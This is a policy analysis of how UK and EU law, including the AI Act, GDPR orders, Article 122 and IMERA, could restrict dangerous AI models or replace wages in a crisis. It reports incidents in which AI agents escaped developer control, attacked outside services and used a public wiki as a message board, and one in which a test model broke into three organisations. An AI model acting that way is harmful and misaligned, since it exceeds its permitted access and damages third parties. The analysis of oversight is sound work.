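How narrow the clause is depends mostly on regulations that nobody has written yet. A definition limited to agents capable of disrupting essential services would justify the government's description, but a looser one could let officials inspect a developer over minor errors, such as an AI office assistant deleting the wrong file. Smith's point about scrutiny is also strong, because Parliament can rarely amend regulations.

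Smith also warns that because Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer, regulation could delay its access to the models it needs for cyber defence. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These delays predate the clause, so they are evidence that some developers react to local rules, but not of how many would react to this one. A developer that sells little in Britain could well leave if designated, while one with large British customers has more to lose and would probably cooperate.

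Other critics want the bill to go further. In November the Lords National Resilience Committee called the bill's scope limited and said the government "appears complacent" about cyber threats. Peers had defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the legislation and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cybersecurity.

Both sides probably overestimate what a British order can do about a model run from abroad. A regulator can designate an American developer and a minister can fine it, but if the company has no British assets, an American court would have to agree to enforce the fine. Cooperation with Washington would be more useful. Under the government's October proposals, officials could share information under the bill only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the US.

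### Three laws already in force

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 is the closest existing model for the proposed ban on risky suppliers. It lets ministers designate a supplier on national security grounds and restrict how telecoms companies use its products. They must consult the companies first where practicable, unless that would harm national security. In October 2022 the government ordered 35 operators to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. A similar order could stop phone and broadband companies from using a foreign AI model to run their networks, wherever its servers were, but they could still carry their customers' traffic to it. An older law, section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, lets ministers have Ofcom suspend or restrict a network provider's services to protect public safety or national security.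 That could work within hours, but suspending a whole provider would be a clumsy way to block one model.

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block or attach conditions to deals that threaten national security. The Act covers company takeovers and purchases of assets such as software and algorithms. In July 2022, ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They can also examine a deal between two foreign companies if the business being bought supplies customers in Britain. Ministers could therefore intervene if a hostile buyer tried to acquire an American AI developer with British customers, or perhaps if a British company licensed a foreign model's weights. They can make interim orders to stop the parties from completing a deal while officials examine it. But the power applies only when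 someone gains control of a company or an asset, so ministers can't use it when a model becomes dangerous without changing owners.

The Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest to a power to block a foreign service. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers or app stores to restrict access to a service that has broken its duties under the Act, even if the company behind it has no presence in Britain. If the likely harm is too serious to wait for proof of a breach, the court can make an interim order. But the duties mainly concern illegal content and the protection of children. As originally passed, the Act covered chatbots only if they let users share content, searched the web or produced pornography. An AI agent could break into a water company without its developer breaching any of these duties. Even a valid order might not stop the agent, because if it were running on rented machines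 in another country, its requests to the model would not pass through a British internet provider.

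## How quickly can European regulators restrict an AI model?

An American developer would find an EU order harder to ignore than a UK one, because disobeying it could mean losing access to a market of about 450 million people. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to restrict AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. By early December, it had only asked developers for information. Italy's data protection authority moved much faster in 2023, when it used a law that does not mention AI to get ChatGPT taken offline in Italy within about a day of its order.

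### From a question to a recall

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products built on them, which it calls systems. Under *Article 88*, only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities can ask it to act. The Act treats the most capable models as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce that risk, secure the models and report serious incidents.

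Enforcement normally starts with a request for documents or other information under Article 91, sometimes after informal talks that the Act calls a structured dialogue. The request must set a deadline. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading or incomplete reply (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

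If the developer's answers to an information request are not good enough, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can skip the request when investigating a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers demand the model's weights, its source code and any access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers did. But it must specify the access it wants and the time limit, and the developer can object to an expert who is not independent.

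Article 93 contains the strongest measures. It lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (European Commission, *Article 93*). Withdrawing a product stops further supply, while recalling it also takes existing copies out of use. A recall would be simple for a model on the developer's own servers but nearly impossible for one that thousands of people had downloaded.

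The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the article doesn't set this condition for a withdrawal or recall. Read literally, the article lets the Commission start with the harshest measure. A court would still expect the Commission to show that the measure was "necessary and appropriate", the test at the start of the article as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*.

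A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure against it. If health, safety or another public interest makes the decision too urgent for that, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it at the developer's request.

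### The new interim power

The July implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act. It does not have to evaluate the model first, so it could in principle act within days. The power took effect on 10 August and has no fixed time limit.

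In the security scenario, the Commission could probably make this finding against a developer whose agents had escaped its control, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage such risks. It would have more difficulty if criminals had misused a model despite reasonable precautions, because the power depends on a breach by the developer.

The shortcut also has a weak legal foundation. In the AI Act, Parliament and the member states' governments authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines. A developer could argue that a power to ban models before any proceedings is a major addition that only those lawmakers could make. The Commission could answer that interim measures are an ordinary part of effective enforcement, but no court has ruled on the point.

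It is also unclear what would happen if a developer refused to comply. The Act lists disobeying an Article 93 measure among the grounds for a fine but does not mention interim measures. Before imposing any fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must also give the developer access to the evidence, partly through outside lawyers and experts who promise to keep it confidential. A developer willing to risk a fine could therefore leave its model online for weeks.

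### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received one. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told journalists that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

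In October the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic about a separate incident, in which a Claude model under test reached the internet and broke into three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. Uuk (2026) noted in November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Office also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

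The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings might open that month or in January. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had announced no fine and no order to restrict a model. This delay is a poor guide to how fast it could act in an emergency, because OpenAI had stopped its agents before the Commission's powers began and there was nothing left to switch off. But the Commission has yet to show that it can act quickly, and a unit of 36 people would struggle to investigate several developers at once.

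The AI Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far, Stanciuc reports. The Commission's case would be easier if the developer was already selling the same model in Europe. If the agents came from an experimental model that was not for sale, the Commission might have no power over it.

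Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about their own models. The second request matters more for speed, because officials who depend on a developer's account of an incident can't act until the developer answers.

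### Reports that arrive after the first day

Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in medical devices and in running essential infrastructure. The developer must report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest:

- two days after becoming aware of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or of a widespread infringement
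- ten days after becoming aware of a death
- 15 days after becoming aware of any other serious incident.

It can send an incomplete report first. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days.

Even the two-day deadline is too slow for agents that spread in an afternoon. It also applies only to "irreversible" disruption, so a hospital that loses its computers for a day and then recovers may not qualify. The duty will have little practical effect for some time, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

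Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty, already in force, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports, including two days for critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. As in the UK bill, the deadlines run only from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. After July's nine-day delay, a report that met the five-day deadline could therefore have reached Brussels two weeks after the first break-in. OpenAI told the public sooner. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

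Developers also disagree with outsiders about what they have to report. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software code, in May, and researchers disclosed the attack in September. A Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report. According to the article, the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI did file a report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. In the first hours of an attack, officials would probably learn more from the victims than from the developer. EU cybersecurity law already requires hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations to send a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident.

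### National bans and the EU check on them

National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of ordinary products, enforce the AI Act against most systems. Under Article 79, an authority evaluates a system if it suspects a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system and sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its national market.

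The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about the ban, and they have three months to object. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must take similar action. If anyone does, the Commission must consult those involved and decide within six months of the original notification whether the ban was justified (Article 81). If it was, the other countries must follow it. If not, the first country must lift it. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, objections are due within 30 days and the Commission must decide within 60.

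The first country's ban stays in place during the EU check, but the check can delay protection elsewhere in the EU by half a year. A company could also use Article 80 to dispute whether its system is high-risk, since that article covers cases where a developer says it is not and the authorities disagree.

The July amendments took the best-known products out of this procedure. The AI Office now solely supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, including ChatGPT and Claude. It can inspect premises in the EU, order corrective action and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If the Italian authority thinks ChatGPT is breaking the AI Act, it can ask the AI Office to step in, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Centralising the work should prevent 27 inconsistent decisions about one product, but it also prevents a worried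 country from acting alone under the Act.

### How Italy stopped ChatGPT

Italy could act alone in 2023 because it used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58 lets a national data protection authority temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data. An AI chatbot processes personal data in almost every conversation, so such a ban effectively shuts down the service.

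On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgency rule that required the full board to approve it later. The Garante cited the leak and also alleged that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT made inaccurate statements about people. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the day after the order.

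On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do to get the ban lifted, such as publishing a clearer privacy notice and letting people object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI made enough of the changes for ChatGPT to return on 28 April, about four weeks after it went offline. The Garante kept investigating and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026.

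The Garante was even quicker with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular in January 2025. On 28 January the regulator asked the companies behind the app what data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data, again under the GDPR.

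DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could reportedly still use it. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, set no end date for its order and announced no settlement like the one that restored ChatGPT in Italy. The orders against the two companies were formally equally fast, but OpenAI obeyed because it wanted to keep its Italian customers, whereas DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority over it.

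Regulators could act quickly in both cases partly because neither company had an office in the EU. When a company has its main European base in one country, that country's data protection authority normally takes the lead. OpenAI has since put an Irish company in charge of its European users' data, so Ireland would now lead. Italy could still issue an urgent order under Article 66 of the GDPR, but only for its own territory and for at most three months.

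Data protection law would also be poorly suited to the security scenario. Agents that break into a hospital process patients' records unlawfully, but a GDPR order needs a company or person responsible for the processing, and at first nobody would know who that was. An authority could order a known developer to stop serving Italian users, but that would do little to stop agents running in another country. The authority's reasons would also have to concern personal data, and agents that shut down a water pump might not touch any.

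### Crisis orders to large platforms

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has a crisis mechanism in Article 36 for extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission can require very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess whether their services are making the threat worse, take measures to limit this, and report back. It can act only if a board of national regulators recommends it. The requirements last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more.

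The platform chooses the measures, so the Commission could not use Article 36 to order a particular AI model switched off. It could require Apple's and Google's app stores to deal with malicious AI apps, or social networks to limit the spread of AI-generated posts that cause panic about a bank. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold for designation, but the duties apply only once the Commission has formally designated a service. Article 36 does not cover cloud companies or data centres. Mass layoffs would not trigger the mechanism unless they led to something like widespread disorder.

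### Why the fastest order may be national

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The AI Act does not change that, and neither do the EU's own emergency powers under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and an internal market emergency law. If AI agents were disabling hospitals in Lyon, the French government could use French law to seize servers or make internet providers block a service, without waiting for the Commission. Courts could still review these measures, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that governments cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security.

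France did something similar in May 2024. During riots in its Pacific territory of New Caledonia, the prime minister had TikTok blocked as the government declared a state of emergency. The block lasted about two weeks, and France's highest administrative court refused to suspend it during that time. In April 2025 the same court ruled the block unlawful. The judges accepted that a government could cut off a social network in exceptional circumstances, but only for as long as it needed to find and put in place less drastic measures. The prime minister had set no end date and had not tried alternatives first.

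A French order against an AI model would probably have to meet similar conditions. It would also leave the model available in the other 26 member states.

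## What can the EU do when ordinary lawmaking is too slow?

The EU normally needs a law to turn a national order like France's TikTok block into a rule for all 27 member states. The Commission proposes the law, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments vote, must approve it. This usually takes more than a year.

The EU has two main ways to act faster. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council make binding rules without Parliament's consent. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (IMERA) is a ready-made crisis law that the Council can activate when trade within the EU breaks down. Neither mentions AI. Article 122 might allow an order against an AI model, but IMERA would be of little use for that.

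### The two halves of Article 122

The first paragraph allows the Council to adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation", in a spirit of solidarity between member states, particularly if there are severe difficulties in the supply of certain products, notably energy. The second paragraph allows it to grant EU financial assistance to a member state if natural disasters or "exceptional occurrences beyond its control" cause or seriously threaten severe difficulties there.

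*Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (Mańko, 2025) describes a short procedure. The Commission proposes a measure and the Council adopts it by qualified majority, which means at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto. Parliament does not vote. The treaty requires the Council to inform Parliament of a decision only if it grants financial assistance, and only after the decision is made.

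Article 122 regulations are not subordinate to ordinary EU legislation, so a developer couldn't have one struck down just because it conflicted with the AI Act. The developer could still argue that the regulation breached the treaties or fundamental rights. In principle, the Council could use Article 122 to let the Commission take a model off the market for three months without an apparent breach, which the Commission's interim power under the AI Act requires.

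Lawyers disagree about when the first paragraph can be used. In a study for Parliament, the legal scholar Merijn Chamon points out that its wording does not require a crisis. The Council's lawyers think that an emergency is necessary and that the measures must be temporary and economic. The head of the Commission's legal service, writing privately, interpreted the economic condition more loosely, so that a non-economic measure qualifies if it has significant economic consequences. An order to disconnect AI agents from hospitals and payment systems would fit this looser interpretation much better than the stricter one.

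### How fast the Council has acted

The Council has used Article 122 for very different purposes since 2010:

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue fund in the euro crisis | 9 May 2010 | 11 May 2010 | 2 |
| Emergency aid during the migration crisis | 2 March 2016 | 15 March 2016 | 13 |
| SURE loans to protect jobs in the pandemic | 2 April 2020 | 19 May 2020 | 47 |
| Reduction in gas use | 20 July 2022 | 5 August 2022 | 16 |
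| SAFE loans for defence | 19 March 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 69 |
| Open-ended freeze of Russian central bank assets | 3 December 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 9 |

These figures exclude the Commission's drafting time. Even so, they suggest that the Council could adopt rules on an AI emergency within days, though not hours, if most governments agreed on what to do.

The Russian asset freeze is the most useful precedent for a security shock. The assets had been frozen since 2022 under sanctions law, which required all 27 governments to renew the freeze every six months. To remove the risk of a veto, the Commission and most governments argued that returning the money to Russia would threaten the European economy. Ambassadors agreed on an updated text on 11 December (NV, *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary*, 2025), and governments approved it in writing the next day by 25 votes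 to two (LaPresse, *Ukraine EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets*, 2025).

If the economic effects of a war can justify freezing a central bank's money, the economic effects of a cyberattack could probably justify restricting an AI model. But the precedent is contested. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze was really foreign policy and that the Council exceeded its powers. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that the freeze should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy (Kreilinger, *Article 122 TFEU*, 2025).

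Kreilinger also describes a practical obstacle to repeating it, since the Council can vote in writing, without a formal meeting, only if every government agrees to use that method. A government that opposed an order against an AI model could make ministers meet first, but could not veto the order.

### The argument over bypassing Parliament

Defenders of Article 122 say that it is fast and that elected national governments approve every measure. Majority voting also prevents one government from holding up help that the others need. This could be decisive in the security scenario, because a country hosting the developer's European headquarters might be reluctant to restrict the developer's model.

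Parliament objects that ministers are making EU law without the only EU institution that voters elect directly. "This is a question of democratic legitimacy," its president, Roberta Metsola, said of the SAFE loans (De La Feld, 2025). In a 2023 resolution on the pandemic, it asked the Commission and Council to use Article 122 less and to give Parliament more control. Ministers answer to their national parliaments, but an outvoted government must still apply the measure, and its parliament can do nothing about it.

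Parliament can also act quickly. In March 2020, it approved a law releasing regional funds for the pandemic, which the EU passed 17 days after the Commission proposed it. The Council took about as long to adopt the gas measure without Parliament. This weakens the argument for using Article 122 when governments have at least two or three weeks, as they did with SAFE, which took ten weeks. Parliament's speed would not help much if the EU needed a decision by the next day.

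Parliament has won some weaker checks. A 2020 joint declaration allows it to ask for talks with the Council on any Article 122 proposal that could appreciably affect the EU budget. The talks last up to two months, or less if urgent, and do not give Parliament a veto. Since July 2024, Parliament's own rules have also provided for its president to invite the Commission's president to explain the choice of Article 122, and for its legal affairs committee to check that choice. The Commission's refusal of the invitation would not by itself be a reason for a court to annul the measure.

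### Parliament's case against the SAFE loans

SAFE (Security Action for Europe) offers member states up to €150 billion in loans to buy defence equipment. Parliament supports the loans, but its legal affairs committee unanimously concluded in April 2025 that Article 122 was the wrong legal basis for them. In June the committee voted 20 to 0, with three abstentions, to recommend a lawsuit (Eunews (2025)). Parliament sued the Council at the EU's Court of Justice on 20 August (case C-560/25).

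The Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025) summarises Parliament's two grounds. Parliament argues that SAFE pursues defence industrial policy, so the Council should have used Article 173, which gives Parliament a vote, and that the Council did not adequately explain its choice of legal basis. Mańko had noticed a related gap in the Commission's original proposal, which cited Article 122 without specifying which of its two paragraphs applied.

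The Commission maintains that Article 122 is the "sole and appropriate legal basis". The case was still undecided on 21 May 2026, when the defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said that annulling the regulation would not automatically suspend the loans (Bonini (2026), in *Kubilius*). Parliament itself has asked the Court to keep the regulation's effects in place. If Parliament won, the Commission would have to propose a replacement under the ordinary procedure, and the loans would probably continue in the meantime.

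For AI, the Court's reasons would matter more than the result. If the Court decided only that building up a defence industry is industrial policy, the ruling would barely affect a short ban on a dangerous model. But it could also set out how urgent, temporary and economic every Article 122 measure must be, and a strict test could rule out most security orders. In *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*, Chieze expects the Court to uphold SAFE but warns that emergency procedures are becoming normal.

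The case also shows that a lawsuit by Parliament can do little about a short measure. SAFE stayed in force after Parliament sued, and nine months later there was still no judgment. A three-month ban on an AI model would have expired long before then, so a lawsuit could have stopped it only if a judge had agreed to suspend it while the case was pending.

### How the internal market law works

The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (IMERA) was a response to the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when member states blocked mask exports to one another and closed borders without coordination. Parliament and the Council passed it in October 2024, two years after the Commission proposed it. Parliament approved the framework in advance, but the Council alone decides when to activate it. The act defines a crisis as a sudden and exceptional event that disrupts supply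 chains or the free movement of goods, services and people. Its preamble gives large-scale cyberattacks as an example.

The law has three modes. In contingency mode, the default, the Commission and member states share early warnings, train staff and run a stress test at least every two years. Companies can volunteer to help write crisis plans. A board of national representatives, chaired by the Commission, advises on this work. Its first formal meeting was due on 4 June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU law tackling supply chain shocks enters into force* (2026).

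The Council can activate vigilance mode, on a proposal from the Commission, if a threat could become an emergency within six months. National authorities then monitor the supply of goods and services that the Council has listed as critically important. They can ask companies for information, but companies do not have to answer.

Emergency mode is for severe disruption that has already begun. As with vigilance mode, the Council activates it on a proposal from the Commission, and it can do so without activating vigilance mode first. Each activation of either mode lasts up to six months, and the Council can extend it. In emergency mode, the Council can also adopt a list of "crisis-relevant" goods and services. The Commission needs this list before it can use its strongest measures.

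Even these measures are mild. If there is a severe shortage of something on the list, or an imminent threat of one, the Commission first asks companies to provide information voluntarily. If that fails, it can make a formal request with a deadline of up to 20 working days, but a company can still explain why it won't provide the information. The Commission can also ask a company to produce certain goods ahead of its other orders, but it must tell the company that it is free to refuse. A company that accepts is protected from claims under its other contracts. If it deliberately or very carelessly breaks its promise, it risks a fine of at most €100,000, which is much milder than the criminal penalties in the US Defense Production Act.

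IMERA is stricter with governments. In emergency mode, member states may not ban exports of crisis-relevant goods or services to one another, and any restrictions they impose in response to the emergency must have a time limit.

### Could AI services, chips or cloud capacity be crisis-relevant?

To go on the list, a good or service must be essential for responding to the crisis. It must also be irreplaceable, unobtainable from other sources, or indispensable to vital social or economic functions.

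Cloud capacity is the strongest candidate for listing. If an attack disabled several data centres, hospitals might urgently need computing power from elsewhere, and IMERA does not exclude cloud services. Listing them would stop a country with many data centres, such as Ireland, from reserving the remaining capacity for its own hospitals. The Commission could recommend that governments share capacity, or buy it on behalf of governments that asked. It could not use the priority procedure to ask a cloud company to serve hospitals first, because that procedure covers only goods.

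An AI service could also qualify, but only if people depended on it. A model that security teams were using to find intruders might qualify, while an office chatbot with several competitors would not. The Council would probably do better to list a type of service, such as AI tools for cyber defence, than a single company's model.

IMERA expressly excludes semiconductors, which have their own EU law. A finished server might count as a separate good, but its most important parts, the chips, would still be excluded. IMERA also excludes electricity and financial services, including payments, so it would not cover two of the services under attack in the security scenario. It would be even less suited to layoffs and a fall in AI shares, because they need not interrupt the movement of goods, services or workers.

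### Who would act on the first day?

IMERA is mainly meant to keep necessary goods and services available, so it contains no power to order a company to switch something off. If the Council listed a model as crisis-relevant, the Commission could try to secure more access to it. The Commission could not use IMERA's formal information requests to ask developers whether the agents were theirs, because those requests cover only production capacity, stocks, planned output and supply problems. IMERA would be more useful after a shutdown, when hospitals and companies needed to replace the system they had lost.

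Article 122 could supply the missing order, but the EU has no police force that could carry it out by entering a data centre and disconnecting its machines. Europol, the EU's law enforcement agency, supports national police forces and cannot use coercion itself. In June 2026 the Commission proposed to expand Europol's cooperation with private companies and its access to national data. Bellaert (2026) concludes in *With greater power comes no extra accountability* that a "European FBI" is still far off and that the proposal does not fix existing weaknesses in Europol's accountability.

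Article 222 of the same treaty, known as the solidarity clause, requires the EU and its members to act jointly if a member state suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster. AI agents that disabled hospitals could count as a man-made disaster even if nobody had launched them deliberately, so officials would not have to identify an attacker first. But the affected country must ask for help, and under the rules for applying the clause it should do so only if the crisis clearly overwhelms its own resources and the EU's usual forms of aid. Other governments could then send technical experts or equipment, but the clause does not give the EU any new power over an AI developer or a cloud company.

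On the first day, orders would therefore have to come from national governments under their own laws. They could share information and try to coordinate through the Council's crisis arrangements, but these do not let the EU overrule a government that refuses to disconnect a data centre. If the agents moved between rented machines in Ireland, Germany and Finland, the response might be only as fast as the slowest of the three governments. An Article 122 regulation could require all three to act, perhaps by the third day.

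The EU could save some of that time by writing the regulation now. The Council has already used Article 122 to create two permanent frameworks that it activates only in an emergency, one for humanitarian aid inside the EU and one for medical supplies. A similar framework for AI could specify who may order a disconnection and which national authority must enforce it. Parliament would have a strong objection, though, because there is plenty of time for the ordinary procedure when a law is drafted before any emergency.

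## How could governments replace lost wages after sudden AI job losses?

The evidence from 2026 does not show AI causing mass unemployment, but AI may be making it harder for young people to get office jobs. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US payroll records and found no economy-wide job losses associated with AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, mostly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the US and the UK. Researchers dispute the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis in an earlier version of the payroll study flawed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues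 accept that their data cannot prove AI is responsible and that the gap shrinks when they account for education.

### Money that can move under existing law

Emergency powers would do little to replace lost wages, because only legislatures can authorise new spending. The US Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it, and British emergency regulations also depend on Parliament for money. In the first weeks, then, a government can pay out only what existing law allows.

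Most wage replacement comes from ordinary unemployment benefit, which officials pay to everyone who qualifies, however many people claim. Most US states pay it for up to 26 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2024), and a state whose fund runs out can borrow from the federal government. British workers can claim Jobseeker's Allowance or Universal Credit. If their employer is insolvent, the government covers their statutory redundancy pay.

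Governments can draw on some other funds, but these are small or can be used only under narrow conditions. The UK Treasury can advance cash from its Contingencies Fund before Parliament votes on it, normally up to 2% of the previous year's approved spending. In March 2020, Parliament raised the limit to 50% for a year. The EU has a fund for workers who lose their jobs in large redundancies, including those caused by automation, but its budget of a few tens of millions of euros a year would provide less than €50 each for a million people.

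In August 2020, a pandemic supplement to unemployment benefits had expired and Congress could not agree on a replacement. President Trump used up to $44 billion of disaster relief money to pay unemployed people an extra $300 a week for about six weeks. He could do this because Covid-19 was already a declared major disaster in every state. AI layoffs probably wouldn't qualify, because the disaster law defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion.

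### From announcement to payment in 2020

During the pandemic, the UK, the US and the EU each created new income support. The table shows the number of days from the first public proposal to the first payment.

| Scheme | Date in 2020 | Day | Step | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK furlough | 20 March | 0 | Chancellor announces the scheme | None yet |
| | 25 March | 5 | Coronavirus Act becomes law | Section 76 lets the Treasury give the tax authority new functions |
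| | 15 April | 26 | Treasury directs the tax authority to run the scheme | Sections 71 and 76 |
| | 20 April | 31 | Employers can claim | The direction |
| | by 28 April | 39 | First payments due | The direction |
| US supplements | 19 March | 0 | Senators introduce the first version of the bill | None yet |
| | 27 March | 8 | President signs the CARES Act | Sections 2102, 2104 and 2107 |
| | 28 March | 9 | States have signed agreements to pay the money | Agreements under the Act |
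| | mid-April | about 27 | Some states are paying the supplement | Section 2104 |
| EU SURE loans | 2 April | 0 | Commission proposes the loans | Article 122 |
| | 19 May | 47 | Council adopts the regulation | Article 122 |
| | 22 September | 173 | Last national guarantee is in place | The regulation |
| | 25 September | 176 | Council approves the first loans | Council decisions under the regulation |
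| | 27 October | 208 | Italy, Spain and Poland receive €17 billion | The same decisions |

Under the furlough scheme, the UK government paid up to 80% of the wages of employees who had no work to do, to a maximum of £2,500 a month. For almost four weeks the scheme had "no authority beyond the government's word", according to Acuity Law's *The Coronavirus Act 2020 Functions of Her Majesty’s Revenue and Customs*. DLA Piper complained in *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme and the Treasury Direction* (2020) that employers were deciding whom to keep on the basis of guidance that changed three times between 4 and 15 April. The chancellor then signed a direction (HM Treasury, 2020) that made HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, responsible for the payments and set out the rules in a schedule.

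That legal route was flexible. Section 71 let a single minister sign for the Treasury, and the government needed only a second direction, made on 22 May, to extend the scheme to the end of June, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Direction made under Sections 71 and 76 of the Coronavirus Act*. But the announcement probably saved jobs before the law did, because employers who trusted the government could delay dismissals while they waited for the money. HMRC could check claims against payroll records that employers already sent it.

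The US CARES Act of 27 March 2020 added $600 a week to every claimant's unemployment benefit until the end of July, paid for 13 more weeks of benefits, and created a benefit for self-employed and gig workers. Congress chose a flat sum largely because many states' old computer systems could not work out a percentage of each person's wage. States could add $600 to existing payments relatively quickly. The benefit for the self-employed took longer because states had no wage records for them, and many states did not start paying it until May.

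SURE could lend governments up to €100 billion for short-time work schemes, which pay part of employees' wages while they work fewer hours or not at all. It was adopted under both parts of Article 122, so it did not need Parliament's consent, but it took nearly seven months to pay out. Every member state first had to sign a guarantee for the loans, which took four months after the Council's vote. National governments were already paying workers by then, so SURE mainly made their schemes cheaper to finance.

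Governments could not use any of these laws again to replace wages lost to AI. Section 76 covers only functions related to coronavirus, the CARES Act supplements have ended, and the SURE regulation allowed loans only until the end of 2022.

### What speed cost and what it bought

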